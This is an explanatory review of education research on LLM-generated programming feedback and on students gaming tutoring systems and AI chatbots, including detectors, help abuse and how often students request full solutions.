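In *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance*, Mihaylova, Logacheva and colleagues (2026) added messages from a language model to an online web development course. For each new assignment, the software chose at random whether a student would see only the error messages from the automatic tests after a failed submission, or also one of three kinds of AI message. None of the AI messages was supposed to contain code. The table converts the researchers' estimates into percentages relative to error messages alone.

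| Kind of message | Time to a correct solution | Number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| One problem, with a fix and the reason for it | 19% less | 9% fewer |
| Up to three problems, each with a fix and a reason | 11% less | 16% fewer |
| Up to three problems, described without a fix | 18% less | 18% fewer |

All the messages saved time, and those that only described the problems did at least as well as those that also gave several fixes and reasons. Students solved most assignments whichever message they saw, and the analysis covered only assignments they solved within half an hour. Mihaylova and colleagues also read the messages that students had marked as poor and found 12 that wrongly recommended fixes for an older version of the technology than the course taught.

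In Heickal and Lan's *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (2026), 215 students in a Python course submitted 6,693 attempts at lab problems. After a failed attempt, a student got the test results alone, the results with a short hint in words, or the results with a test case on which the program should fail. For the faulty isRepeated, the hint might mention the self-comparison, and the test case could be the array 4, 7, 9.

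Students who received hints in words had about 2.3 times the odds of eventually solving the problem, compared with students who received only test results. (If 80% of students succeeded without a hint, this would mean about 90% with one.) Test cases made no reliable difference, partly because only 66% of them were valid, and even a correct program would have failed another 24%. But valid test cases did not shorten students' debugging either, perhaps because a beginner who sees that the input 4, 7, 9 gives the wrong result still has to find out why.

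Heickal and Lan call their findings associations because the software gave help only after failed attempts, and weaker students fail more often. They also acknowledge that they did not measure retention or transfer to new problems. This matters because in the iSnap study, people given code and text hints got further on the polygon task than people without hints, but did no better on the next task, when they had no help.

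### How much comes from the text, and how much from the student

In the iSnap experiment, the group that got code with text did 8 percentage points better on the two repeated objectives than the group that got no hints. The group that also had to answer a question explaining the code did another 18 points better, so about two-thirds of the total gain came with the explaining. The groups were small, however, and the plausible range runs from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 25 for the first step, and from a gain of 2 points to a gain of 35 for the second. Explaining probably had an effect, though its size is uncertain, and code with text alone may have had no effect on later work.

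People in the mathematics experiment gained from text without anyone asking them to explain it, which seems to contradict this. But they then had to try new problems using a strategy they hadn't known, and they could only find it in the explanation. Text is probably most useful to students who cannot work out the method from what they already have, such as a struggling student who cannot trace a corrected loop.

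Asking struggling beginners to explain may be the wrong kind of help. Before their main experiment, Marwan and colleagues interviewed ten first-year students who had never programmed. Some liked how the prompts to explain made them stop and think, but one objected that the question "is not giving me anything back". Most of the students who disliked the prompts had also failed to finish both tasks. The earlier research that Marwan and colleagues cite is mixed. In one biology class, prompts to explain were particularly useful to students with little prior knowledge, but other work found that such students don't know enough to construct an explanation.

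A direct test would need people who explain code hints that come without text. The first iSnap experiment had 21 of them, and 19 people who explained hints that came with text, but Marwan, Lytle and colleagues did not report the two groups' programming results separately. They did report on the explanations. At least half of the people who had only code to explain never connected a hint to their own program, and at least half never connected one to a programming concept.

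## What is gaming the system, and does it cause poor learning?

An explanation can help students only if they read it, and some skip it to get to the next exercise sooner. Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols*, trace this observation back to the 1970s, when some students took the correct answer from a program's feedback, ignored the rest and moved on. Thirty years later the behaviour still had no settled name. Ryan Baker, who has done much of the research on it, recalls in *Gaming the System* that some people called it "sleazing", a term from a high-school student. He held a contest for a better term, and the computer scientist Desney Tan won with "gaming the system".

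### Gaming, cheating and being off task

In *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (2004), Baker, Corbett and colleagues defined gaming as systematically misusing the software's feedback and help instead of thinking about the material. They described two forms: help abuse, in which a pupil clicks quickly through the hints until the answer appears, and systematic guessing, in which a pupil enters 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, or ticks every box in a multiple-choice question, until the software accepts an answer.

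Gaming differs from cheating because it breaks no rule. Baker and colleagues compare it with coaching for the SAT, the American college admission test. Coaching companies openly teach students to guess better by studying how the questions are built, and most people accept this but not copying from a neighbour. A pupil who clicks the hint button ten times is likewise doing something the software allows.

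Gaming also differs from off-task behaviour, such as chatting or staring out of the window, because a pupil who games is still using the software and may finish more problems than anyone else. The 2004 paper nevertheless counted gaming as off-task behaviour, and Baker later wrote that he had regretted the title ever since.

According to the time-on-task hypothesis, which goes back to the psychologist John Carroll, pupils learn less when they spend less time engaged with the material. If lost time were the only problem, a minute of gaming should do about as much harm as a minute of chatting.

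### What observers saw in five classrooms

Baker and colleagues tested this with 70 pupils aged about 12 to 14, in five mathematics classes in the north-eastern United States. The pupils spent two class periods learning to draw scatterplots with a Cognitive Tutor, a program that guides pupils through problems step by step and offers hints. Before and after these lessons, they drew a scatterplot on paper from data that included irrelevant variables.

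Two observers watched the classes, looking at one pupil at a time for 20 seconds in an order set beforehand. They watched from the corner of an eye while appearing to look at someone else. They made 563 observations, about eight per pupil. The table shows the behaviours they saw other than working, and how each correlated with the post-test score.

| Behaviour | Share of observations | Pupils seen doing it at least once | Correlation with post-test |
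|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming the system | 3% | 24% | −0.38 |
| Chatting about something else | 11% | 41% | −0.19 |
| Doing nothing | 3% | 21% | −0.08 |
| Other solitary activity, such as reading a magazine | 1% | 9% | −0.08 |

Only the correlation for gaming was statistically significant. It was about as strong as the post-test's correlation with the pretest (0.32) or with general achievement in the course (0.36), and it barely changed, to −0.34, when the researchers adjusted for both. Students spent far more time chatting than gaming, but chatting was less strongly linked to learning, which the time-on-task hypothesis does not predict.

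But the pupils who gamed knew less to begin with. Baker and colleagues identified eight frequent gamers, whom they saw gaming in more than 10% of observations. These eight averaged 8% on the pretest, while the 53 pupils never seen gaming averaged 49%. Perhaps pupils game because they are lost, and would have learned little anyway.

The researchers compared the frequent gamers with the 24 non-gamers who had done equally badly on the pretest, scoring no more than 17%. The non-gamers' average rose from 7% before the lesson to 68% after it, while the frequent gamers' average rose from 8% to 44%.

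That is a gap of 24 points between pupils with similar pretest scores, but with only eight frequent gamers it was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). A rough calculation from the published figures gives a plausible range from 5 points in the gamers' favour to 53 points against them. The groups may also have differed in what they knew at the start. Their pretest scores of 7% and 8% were so close to zero that the test could hardly distinguish a pupil who nearly understood scatterplots from one who was completely lost.

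The measure of gaming was crude, too. Three per cent of 563 observations is about 17, and the observers saw 17 pupils gaming, so they must have caught most of them only once. A pupil seen gaming once in eight observations counted as a frequent gamer, and some of the 24 "non-gamers" surely gamed while nobody was looking. Such errors usually hide a real difference rather than create one, so the true gap between gamers and non-gamers could be wider than 24 points.

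### How researchers find gaming in logs

Observers can watch only one pupil at a time, but software can log every click for people to read and judge. Zhang and colleagues took the logs of ten university students solving chemistry problems and cut them into 117 clips of eight actions each. Two researchers first judged 100 clips separately and agreed on nearly all.

Reading logs by hand is too slow for hundreds of pupils, so Paquette and colleagues wrote rules that imitate such judgements. Vanacore, Gurung and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Gamification on Gamers*, applied these rules as a detector to American seventh-graders learning algebra with ASSISTments, an online homework system. The detector cuts each log into 20-second stretches and labels the actions mainly by the pauses around them. An answer within 5 seconds counts as a guess. Spending 3 seconds or less on each hint counts as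 searching for the bottom-out hint, and spending 9 seconds or more counts as reading. The detector then looks for any of 13 sequences of labelled actions.

Here is an invented example. Three pupils have to solve 3x + 6 = 21, for which the answer is 5.

| Pupil | Log, in seconds after the problem opens | Flagged as gaming? |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3: enters 1, wrong. 5: enters 2, wrong. 7: enters 3, wrong. 9: enters 4, wrong. 11: enters 5, right. | Yes |
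| Ben | 2: asks for a hint. 4: asks for the next. 6: asks for the last, which gives x = 5. 9: enters 5, right. | No |
| Cleo | 14: enters 9, wrong. 22: asks for a hint. 34: enters 5, right. | No |

Ann's first three attempts match one of the 13 sequences, in which a student makes three quick attempts with different answers and gets the first two wrong. Cleo made an honest mistake, adding 6 to 21 instead of subtracting it. She paused before asking for help and spent 12 seconds on the hint, so nothing in her log looks like gaming.

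The detector misses Ben, although he did exactly what Baker and colleagues described as help abuse, because all 13 sequences contain at least one wrong answer and he never gave one. The rules therefore catch help abuse only when a pupil also makes errors. Ben is the pupil who most resembles a student pasting in a code-only answer, so a low count from a detector like this would be weak evidence of how often students do that.

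### Help abuse in programming homework

In programming, the closest research is on the code hints in iSnap. Marwan, Dombe and Price (2020), in *Unproductive Help-seeking in Programming*, studied 50 students in an introductory course for non-computing majors. The students could request unlimited hints on two homework assignments, drawing a square spiral and writing a number-guessing game. The researchers replayed the logs and sorted what they saw into three kinds of help abuse and two kinds of help avoidance.

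| Behaviour | What the student did | Spiral | Guessing game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate help (abuse) | Asked for hints before trying anything | 8% | 15% |
| High frequency (abuse) | Asked for many hints in quick succession, such as five in a minute, and followed them | 20% | 22% |
| Unneeded help (abuse) | Showed they could make progress alone, then relied on hints | 24% | 33% |
| No use (avoidance) | Struggled for a long time without asking for a hint | 14% | 24% |
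| Stopped use (avoidance) | Asked early on, then stopped asking even when stuck | 16% | 4% |
| None of these | Used help productively | 42% | 26% |

A student could show more than one kind of abuse, so adding the first three rows could count some students more than once. On the spiral, 58% of students used help unproductively and 30% avoided it, so at least 28% abused it. The same subtraction gives at least 46% for the guessing game.

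The students in the "unneeded help" row are perhaps the most surprising. Some completed half the program with few or no hints, then switched to following hints almost exclusively, and a few deleted all the code they had written. These students could at least start the program, and they may not have been stuck at all.

Other categories are open to dispute. In the geometry tutor that Aleven and Koedinger studied, a pupil who clicks quickly past hints is abusing them. Marwan and colleagues did not count this as abuse in programming unless the student also followed the hints, because a program can be written in many ways and a beginner may have to look at several hints to find a relevant one. They were stricter about students who asked for a hint at the start. Aleven and colleagues accept that a pupil may not know where to begin, but Marwan and colleagues reply that such a student needs fuller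 help, like an example, rather than a single suggested edit. That is a sensible criticism of the hints, but it seems hard to blame students for using the only help available.

The logs did not record students' motives, and the study of the two assignments did not measure what students learned. For the second assignment, only one researcher labelled each student's log.

### Why estimates of prevalence run from 3% to 94%

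Published figures for gaming vary widely, mostly because they are percentages of different things. In the 2004 classrooms, observers saw 24% of pupils gaming. A later review by Baker, Walonoski and colleagues (2008), *Why Students Engage in "Gaming the System" Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments*, puts the share of students who game at least some of the time at 10% to 40% across several systems. Vanacore and colleagues flagged 94% of their pupils for gaming at least once, but only 4.6% of the 89,960 stretches of log contained gaming.

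The longer observers watch, the more pupils they will catch gaming. If every pupil gamed 3% of the time, an observer who glanced at a pupil eight times would have a 1 − 0.97⁸, or about 22%, chance of catching them at least once, which is close to the 24% that the observers saw. Vanacore and colleagues had about 224 stretches of log per pupil, for which the same calculation gives 99.9%. Real gaming comes in bursts, so both figures would be somewhat lower in practice. The 24% and the 94% could still describe much the same behaviour, and the 24% does not mean that three-quarters of the pupils never gamed.

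The detector's mistakes add up in the same way. If it wrongly flagged only one honest stretch in a hundred, it would still flag about 89% of pupils who had never gamed at least once. It is more useful to count the pupils who game a lot. Vanacore and colleagues found that 9% of their pupils gamed in at least 10% of stretches. In the 2004 study, 11% of pupils met a similar threshold, although that figure rests on very few observations.

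Zhang and colleagues found gaming in 33% of their clips, which each contained eight actions instead of lasting 20 seconds. The ten students used a tutor with many hints and small steps. According to Zhang and colleagues, 20% to 40% is typical of tutors with that design, compared with 3% to 10% in many other studies.

Aleven and colleagues reported that 72% of pupils' actions in the geometry tutor were unproductive ways of dealing with help. This well-known figure is not a measure of gaming because, as Marwan and colleagues correctly describe it, it covers pupils who avoided help they needed as well as those who abused it. A pupil who keeps struggling without asking for a hint is doing nearly the opposite of gaming.

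### Why students game

In the 2004 paper, Baker and colleagues offered two explanations for gaming. Students might have performance goals, caring more about finishing problems or looking successful than about learning. Or they might suffer from learned helplessness, in which people blame early failures on a lack of ability and start avoiding anything difficult. The researchers thought lack of interest was an unlikely cause, because frequent gamers spent about as much time on chatting and other distractions as pupils who never gamed (15% of observations against 14%).

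Other researchers and teachers thought that performance goals lead students to game the system. The first proper test of this idea was *Do Performance Goals Lead Students to Game the System?* (2005), in which Baker, Roll and colleagues asked 102 pupils questions such as whether they would rather have problems that teach them a lot or problems that make them look smart. The correlation between performance goals and harmful gaming, the kind that goes with poor learning, was 0.00. Pupils with performance goals worked slightly more slowly than the rest, with a median of 4.9 seconds per step compared with 4.4, and tended to make fewer errors. They seem to have cared about getting each step right, which would have given them no reason to guess.

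The 2008 paper tested a wider set of 13 possible explanations, using questionnaires from the same 102 pupils, another 108, and 323 who had used ASSISTments for a year. Performance goals again explained almost none of the gaming. The clearest results came from ASSISTments, where pupils gamed more if they had found many problems frustratingly hard (a correlation of 0.23), and less if they liked their mathematics class (−0.21) or thought they were good at mathematics (−0.26). In the group of 108, pupils who said they try to finish whatever they begin also gamed less (−0.26).

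These links are weak. A correlation of 0.26 accounts for about 7% of the differences between pupils. The researchers also tried dozens of questions, some of which would have produced a link by chance. The ASSISTments pupils answered at the end of the year, when a year of gaming and bad results could itself have put them off mathematics.

The results fit helplessness better than performance goals, but only partly. Pupils who gamed harmfully did so mainly on the steps they found hardest, and gamers were slightly less likely to believe that hard work pays off in mathematics. But helpless pupils should also be anxious, and the 102 pupils' answers showed no link between gaming and anxiety. Vanacore and colleagues later found that pupils who were more anxious about mathematics probably gamed less. Frustration with problems that are too hard describes these pupils better than fear of failing. Of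 the 18 teachers Baker and colleagues surveyed, 12 also put frustration among the top three reasons pupils game.

Pupils who called mathematics boring gamed slightly more, but the link fell just short of statistical significance. Researchers have more often attributed boredom to lesson design. LearnLab's *Baker – Closing the Loop* lists features of algebra lessons associated with more gaming, including unclear toolbar icons, a first step in an unexpected place, and hints about abstract principles. It proposes that such features bore or confuse pupils, which leads them to game. The page describes a plan to test this by randomly assigning pupils to an ordinary lesson or to redesigned versions with a giant arrow pointing the way and fewer abstract hints.

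If that is right, gaming depends more on the lesson than on the pupil. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2009 analysis by Baker and others in which features of the lessons accounted for up to 56% of the variation in gaming, more than five times as much as traits such as interest in mathematics. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers coded 79 possible differences between only 22 lessons, and some would match the data by chance. In *Erratum*, Baker, de Carvalho and colleagues also corrected an error, withdrawing the finding that pupils gamed more in lessons without story problems. Pupils had gamed less in those lessons than the amount of text alone would predict.

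Still, other evidence supports the idea that some material leads to more gaming. Vanacore and colleagues detected no gaming on about three-quarters of their problems, and more on "check all that apply" questions than on most other types. Part of that difference could come from the detector, because ticking boxes quickly is an easy pattern to spot. A student's gaming count therefore depends on which problems the student was given. *Item Response Theory-Based Gaming Detection* describes a detector that adjusts for this with a statistical method from exam design, which separates a question's difficulty from a student's ability. On three datasets, its scores were more closely linked to learning than those of the unadjusted detector.

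None of these explanations requires that students stop thinking when they game the system, and Zhang and colleagues found that students keep thinking. Their ten students thought aloud as they worked. They spoke more while gaming, averaging 105 words per clip compared with 74, and were more likely to read out or repeat the tutor's hints and feedback (46% of clips compared with 24%). They were less likely to say what they planned to do next. One student read a hint about molecular weight, said "I'll just put 3204 here" and typed it in.

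Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence for Baker's earlier idea that gaming is "self-regulated non-learning", in which a student manages the work deliberately but aims to get through it rather than learn from it. However, reading a hint aloud makes a student say more without thinking more, and the participants were ten paid volunteers with a researcher beside them. Baker recalls a colleague whose students stopped gaming in the laboratory as soon as she told them to. In classrooms, he writes, pupils typically start again once the teacher walks away.

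### Whether gaming causes the poor learning

Gaming probably reduces pupils' learning, but by less than the correlations suggest, because the pupils who game most were already behind. The link itself is well established, and Baker and colleagues found it again in 2005, with a correlation of −0.33 between harmful gaming and post-test scores after adjusting for the pretest. Gaming that their software classed as non-harmful had no significant link with post-test scores.

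That replication is less independent than it looks, because the researchers trained the detector partly on pupils' test scores so that it could separate pupils who gamed and still learned from those who gamed and did not. Poor learning was therefore part of how they defined "harmful" gaming, which can exaggerate the correlation between gaming and poor learning. The division does make sense, since Shih, Koedinger and Scheines found that some pupils who went to the last hint in the geometry tutor paused over it and learned.

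Other researchers have followed pupils for years. Vanacore and colleagues cite studies in which pupils who gamed more did worse on state tests and were less likely to go to college, and Zhang and colleagues cite others linking gaming to lower grades and a lower chance of taking a degree in science or technology. The later failures cannot have caused the earlier gaming, but weakness in the subject could explain both. A pupil who is weak at mathematics at 13 is likely to game and to do badly in mathematics at 17, even if gaming does no harm, and following pupils for longer does not rule this out.

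A better test is to change the software so that pupils cannot game it in the usual ways. If gaming holds pupils back, the gamers should then catch up. Vanacore and colleagues checked this with data from a randomized trial in ten American schools. One group of 402 pupils solved algebra problems in ASSISTments with hints and marking available immediately. Another 385 got the same problems with only one attempt at each, and saw no marks or hints until they had finished the set. Two further groups played algebra games instead.

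The researchers could detect gaming only in the group with immediate help. They used earlier test scores and other information to estimate how much each of the other pupils would have gamed with immediate help. They then asked whether pupils with a strong tendency to game did better when help came late.

In the group with immediate help, pupils with a stronger tendency to game did much worse on the post-test, even after adjusting for earlier scores. Each step up the researchers' scale, which multiplies the odds of gaming in any 20 seconds by about 2.7, went with a score 0.51 standard deviations lower. With delayed help, the same step went with a score about 0.41 standard deviations lower, so the delay removed only about a fifth of the gap. Pupils in the delayed group had no hints to abuse and no second attempts to guess with, which suggests that most of the gap reflects something else about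 pupils who tend to game.

The trial does not settle whether gaming causes poor learning. Hints and instant marking also help pupils learn, and pupils with an average tendency to game did worse without them, so the gamers may have lost useful help as well as the chance to abuse it. Pupils who wanted to rush could still type anything and move on. The estimate of a fifth is also imprecise, as the researchers put the probability that delay helped gamers more than others at about 90%.

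Two other experiments suggest that gaming plays a larger role in poor learning. In 2006 Baker and colleagues added an animated dog to a Cognitive Tutor. The dog looked frustrated when a pupil gamed, and the software gave extra exercises on the material the pupil had skipped. Pupils with the dog gamed less and scored higher on the post-test than a control group, but the extra exercises alone might have raised their scores. In 2021 Richey and colleagues found that pupils learned more from a game version of a mathematics tutor than from an ordinary version, and that the drop in gaming accounted statistically for the whole gain. But the game version also had features such as characters and a story, and this kind of analysis cannot rule out that the same features both reduced gaming and helped pupils learn in other ways.

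## Do students game AI tutors?

Some students game AI tutors, but nobody yet knows how many. Researchers have mostly counted requests for finished programs, which a general chatbot provides when asked. Whether such a request counts as gaming depends largely on what the student does with the program afterwards, which chat logs rarely show.

### Does the old definition fit a chatbot?

*Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling* (2025) repeats the usual definition of gaming, which is exploiting the mechanics of educational software to advance without engaging with the content. Rushing through hints fits this definition well, because designers write hints for students to read.

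A chatbot has no sequence of hints to click through. A student who pastes the faulty isRepeated function into ChatGPT with the words "Fix this" gets a corrected loop at once. She hasn't exploited a loophole, because the product normally works this way.

However, the chatbot is only one part of the system the student uses. Her course assigns isRepeated to teach nested loops, but its automatic tests cannot identify who wrote the code. A student who copies the loop from another browser window exploits this weakness and passes. Ben, the invented pupil who clicked through his hints and typed 5, did much the same. He would have learned about as much if he had copied the 5 from another window.

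The second argument is more convincing, but it applies only to students who do not think about the code. Suppose three students send the same "Fix this" message. One pastes in the new loop and moves on. Another traces 4, 7, 9 through both versions to see why the old one failed. The third knew that the loop should start at i + 1 and had mistyped it. Only the first is gaming the tutor, but a reader of the chat log could not tell that from their requests.

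The definition fits more easily when a tutor has guardrails, because they make the designers' purpose clear. A student who ignores every hint and keeps demanding code until the tutor provides it is exploiting how the software responds. Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, link this to hint abuse in older tutors and treat both as executive help-seeking. But they argue that bypassing a tutor's guidance does not always harm learning. A student who has been stuck for hours may need a direct answer, and another may ignore the tutor's question because she has a better one of her own.

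### What an unrestricted chatbot gives

Students may not need to game a general chatbot, because it gives solutions so readily. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, rated 14,637 replies that 203 students received in a university course on artificial intelligence. The replies came from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, whose only instruction was "You are a helpful assistant." The conversations come from StudyChat, a public dataset that several research groups have analysed. The students had already taken basic computing courses.

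The table shows the five levels of the scale, with invented replies about isRepeated.

| Level | Example | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal: no useful help | "I can't complete your assignment for you." | 2.2% |
| Prompting: asks the student to think or try | "What should the function return for 4, 7, 9?" | 2.0% |
| Hinting: indicates a concept or the place of an error | "Check where the inner loop starts." | 0.3% |
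| Explaining: describes an approach the student must still apply | A description of how to compare every pair of elements once | 40.3% |
| Solving: gives a complete solution to the student's own task | The corrected function | 55.2% |

Lee and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to assign the levels, and two of them checked it by rating 300 replies by hand. Its ratings matched theirs for about three-quarters of these replies. Of its 73 errors, 57 were solutions it had labeled as explanations. If its error rates were the same throughout, about 65% of all replies were complete solutions.

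The scale does not separate code alone from code with text. A corrected loop counts as Solving with or without an explanation of why the old loop failed. A finished paragraph for a written report also counts as Solving. The share of code-only answers must therefore be smaller than the share of solutions, possibly much smaller.

Students also received solutions they had not asked for. Of 4,568 questions about concepts, such as how a Python library works, 1,850 (40%) got a reply that the model rated as a complete solution. A student who asks why isRepeated returns 1 for 4, 7, 9 may get the corrected function along with the explanation. Receiving a solution is therefore poor evidence that a student was trying to avoid the work.

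After a solution, the student's next message was most often a request to write code or prose (29.7%). After an explanation, it was most often a question about a concept (40.5%). Students who ask for writing are also the ones who get the most solutions, so this difference doesn't show that solutions encourage students to ask for more. Among students who had just made a writing request, nearly the same share made another after a solution (48.0%) as after an explanation (47.2%).

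Lee and colleagues also tried to predict marks on three exams that students took without AI. Previous marks and the kinds of messages students had sent accounted for 12% to 30% of the variation in exam marks. Adding the average level of the replies raised this by one or two percentage points, and none of the increases was statistically significant. Because nearly all replies were explanations or solutions, students differed little in the help they received, so the analysis could easily have missed an effect of solutions on learning.

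Abrar, Sharmin and Barmaki (2026), in *When LLM Tutoring Responses Work*, came closer to isolating code-only answers. They used the same conversations but separately labeled replies that contained a solution with little explanation as "direct answers". Students continued productively in their next message, for instance by applying the reply or asking a meaningful follow-up question, after 62.7% of direct answers and 79.5% of replies that explained before answering. The rate for direct answers was the lowest for any main type of reply.

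However, replies that were mainly code had a separate label, and 78.1% of them were followed by a productive message from the student. Some of these replies must also have contained little explanation. The measure is generous, since it counts a student who just carries on with the assignment as productive. The type of reply was only weakly linked to what students did next, and replies were not assigned at random. The clearest warning is about debugging. When a student seemed very confused, the problem remained unresolved after 15.0% of replies that gave a direct answer, compared with 8.3% of other replies, though the direct answers may have gone to students with harder bugs.

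### What students ask for

In some classes nearly everyone asks for the whole program. *Tracing Prompt-Level Trajectories to Understand Student Learning with AI in Programming Education* (Shao, Feijóo-García and colleagues, 2026) covers 163 students in an introductory Python course. They had one 50-minute lecture to finish a partly written number-guessing game. They could use ChatGPT or any other AI tutor, and had to hand in their chat transcripts with their code.

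Of the 146 students with usable submissions, 135 asked for a complete solution at least once, and four asked the AI to explain its code. 119 students submitted AI-written code unchanged. Fifty-two students needed only one message. The teacher had tried to prevent this by leaving gaps in a prepared program and including features that language models often got wrong, such as counting attempts over several rounds.

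Some students also asked for repairs without looking for the fault themselves. Twenty-seven students told the AI at least once to fix the program without saying what was wrong with it, and eight alternated between asking for new code and asking for repairs without settling on a working version. This resembles systematic guessing in older tutors, except that the AI produces the guesses and the student only reports that they failed.

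Still, the rules allowed all of this, and the time limit encouraged it. Students also had to submit a transcript, which gave those who wanted no help a reason to send a message, and ten handed in programs that had little in common with the AI's. Students who got the entire program with one message and submitted it had a median of 113 points out of 130, compared with 103 for those who barely used the AI. Copying the solution was therefore a sensible way to get a good mark, and the transcripts cannot show how many students read the code first.

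Groher and colleagues' Python tutor, which gives hints instead of complete programs, received far fewer requests for solutions. Of the 304 questions they classified, 47 (15%) asked the tutor to write code, while 61 asked about a concept and 38 asked how to do something. But the researchers left out questions that students sent with their code or the task attached, which may have included more requests for a solution. Most of these students had also used ChatGPT or something similar, so a tutor with guardrails may receive better questions partly because students can take their requests for finished programs elsewhere.

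### How often students resist guidance

Kobler and colleagues tried to measure how often students disregard a tutor's guidance. They analysed 100 conversations from StudyChat and 400 from four teaching tools that use questions and hints to guide students in biochemistry, medical sciences and data science.

Their measure starts with scaffolding, which means help that leads a student towards an answer without stating it. OpenAI's model GPT-5 looked for scaffolding in the tutor's messages and sorted the student's response to each instance. Accepting means that the student worked with the guidance, and resisting means that she demanded the answer or showed frustration. A student who sidestepped the guidance was bypassing, and a mixed response combined some engagement with some resistance. The score for a conversation is:

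```
            resisting + 0.5 × bypassing + 0.25 × mixed
resistance = ------------------------------------------
                 number of scaffolding attempts
```

Suppose a tutor gives a student five hints about isRepeated. She works with the first two (0 points each), ignores the third (0.5), answers the fourth with "just give me the code" (1), and makes half an attempt at the fifth before asking for the answer (0.25). Her score is the average, 1.75 / 5 = 0.35. A student who accepted every hint would score 0, and one who refused every hint would score 1. Kobler and colleagues chose the weights from their teaching experience, so there is no evidence that ignoring a hint is half as bad as refusing it.

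The average score was 0.227 for the four teaching tools and 0.223 for StudyChat. Kobler and colleagues conclude that students systematically avoid guidance, and report that 49.0% ignored it, 20.8% reworded their request and 18.3% asked directly for the answer. These percentages can't cover all responses to guidance, because the average score would then be about 0.53, so they presumably cover only the responses that avoided it. An average of 0.22 hardly shows systematic avoidance, since it would result if students flatly refused guidance about one time in five and cooperated the rest of the time.

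The similar scores are also weak evidence about whether restrictions change students' behaviour, because the StudyChat chatbot seldom held anything back and so gave students few hints to resist. A comparison of two tutors in one biochemistry course is more informative. Students scored 0.156 with the first tutor, which asked guiding questions but gave answers when pressed. Later in the semester, the same students scored 0.326 with a stricter tutor. They may have resisted more because the stricter tutor withheld more, but they were also closer to their exams. Many used the tutors mainly for revision, and 59.7% of the stricter tutor's use fell in a single exam week.

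Software for detecting copied assignments in conversations can also be badly wrong. In the medical course, the automatic analysis flagged 72% of conversations as driven by assignments, while human raters flagged 7%. Students there were practising on past exam questions, as their teachers had intended. Across all five datasets, the raters saw no sign of dependence on assignments in 81% of the conversations they checked. A similar detector for gaming would flag many students who were only revising.

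Neagu and colleagues measured what they call uptake, the opposite of resistance. A language model rated how far each student followed the tutor's lead, on a scale from −1 (the student sets the agenda) to 1 (the student follows the tutor). Average uptake ranged from 0.59 to 0.80 in four research collections of tutoring dialogues, but language models played some or all of the students in three of the collections. Real students averaged 0.30 to 0.68 with three chatbots that used scaffolding, and about zero with two that did not. The 0.68 came from conversations that the dataset's creators had selected as good examples.

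These averages exclude students who ask for a solution and then leave, because Neagu and colleagues removed all conversations with only one exchange. In the class that Shao and colleagues studied, 59 of the 146 students had such a conversation. Low uptake can also be a good sign. If the tutor asks where the inner loop starts, and the student instead asks why comparing an element with itself matters, she isn't following the tutor but is still thinking about the program.

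### A "See Solution" button that students were free to press

Kapoor and colleagues gave students easy, open access to solutions. The 885 participants had three C exercises, including isRepeated, and once they had started a chat, they could press "See Solution" for code with an explanation. The teachers demonstrated the button in a lecture and told students they were welcome to use the generated solution without penalty.

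Half the students (440) used it at least once, and 14% used it on all three exercises. The table divides the students into quarters by their average on three supervised paper exams.

| Exam average | Never used it | On one exercise | On two | On all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 48% | 20% | 13% | 19% |
| Second quarter | 46% | 16% | 23% | 16% |
| Third quarter | 49% | 18% | 21% | 12% |
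| Highest quarter | 58% | 18% | 15% | 9% |

The lowest quarter of students was twice as likely as the highest to use the button every time, a difference of 10 percentage points (plausible range about 4 to 16). But nearly half of the lowest quarter never pressed it, about the same share as in the two middle quarters. Only a minority of weaker students always turned to solutions, and they may have needed help every time.

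Students used the button much less on isRepeated (17%) than on the other two exercises, which were testing for prime numbers (39%) and summing neighbouring cells in a grid (38%). This may be partly because the ordinary chatbot, like CodeHelp, could describe the whole fix in words. If so, counting button presses would miss students who got the answer from the chatbot.

Afterwards, 839 students explained why they had or had not used the button. Those who had used it mostly said they were stuck or wanted to check their work. Others were short of time or curious whether the AI would get the answer right. Some blamed themselves. One wrote "I honestly just got lazy", and another asked the teachers not to "give us the option to be lazy". Students who had avoided the button wanted to solve the problems themselves or had found the chatbot's hints sufficient. A few said using it felt like cheating,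 although the teachers had explicitly allowed it.

These explanations earned a small part of the lab mark, so students had some reason to look diligent, which makes their admissions of laziness more believable than their claims of curiosity. The logs give mixed evidence on the complaints about time. Students who began on the last day were no more likely to use the button than those who began several days earlier, and about half of each group used it. In the lowest quarter, 52% of solution requests came on the last day, compared with 8% in the highest, but the lowest quarter also did most of its work that day.

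Two features of the setup could have increased the use of the button. The chatbot with guardrails did not receive the text of the exercise, so a student who described the problem badly got poor hints. The three exercises together were worth only 0.1% of the course mark, so students may have seen little reason to spend long on them.

### Which behaviour counts as gaming

A student can game an AI tutor without breaking any rule. Pupils who rushed through hints in older tutors broke no rule either, which is why Baker and colleagues distinguished gaming from cheating. Students game a tutor when they get past an exercise by relying on what the software will give or accept, without trying to understand the material. The table applies this definition to the behaviour that researchers have observed.

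| Behaviour | Evidence | Gaming? |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing a solution after passing the tests | A small share of Kapoor's students did this | No, it is a way to check one's work |
| Viewing a permitted solution when stuck | A common reason among Kapoor's students | No, if the student then studies it |
| Requesting a solution to every exercise | 122 of Kapoor's 885 students | Possibly; it depends on whether they tried first and read the result |
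| Asking a chatbot for the whole program and submitting it unread | 119 of Shao's 146 students submitted AI code unchanged; nobody knows how many had read it | Yes |
| Asking for one repair after another until the program passes | Eight of Shao's students went through repeated repairs | Yes, if they never look for the fault |
| Refusing hints and insisting on the answer | Part of Kobler's resistance score | Usually, unless the hints do not address the problem |
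| Ignoring the tutor's question to ask one's own | Counts as low uptake for Neagu and colleagues | No |

Some students also try to get round a tutor's restrictions. Neagu and colleagues point out that students risk little by trying, because there is no human tutor to embarrass them. Getting round a restriction looks more like gaming than pressing a permitted button does, because the student is deliberately working against the tutor's design. But the student's aim still matters. A student who already understands nested loops and only wants to see the notation loses little by getting the code, and may reasonably find the restriction a nuisance.

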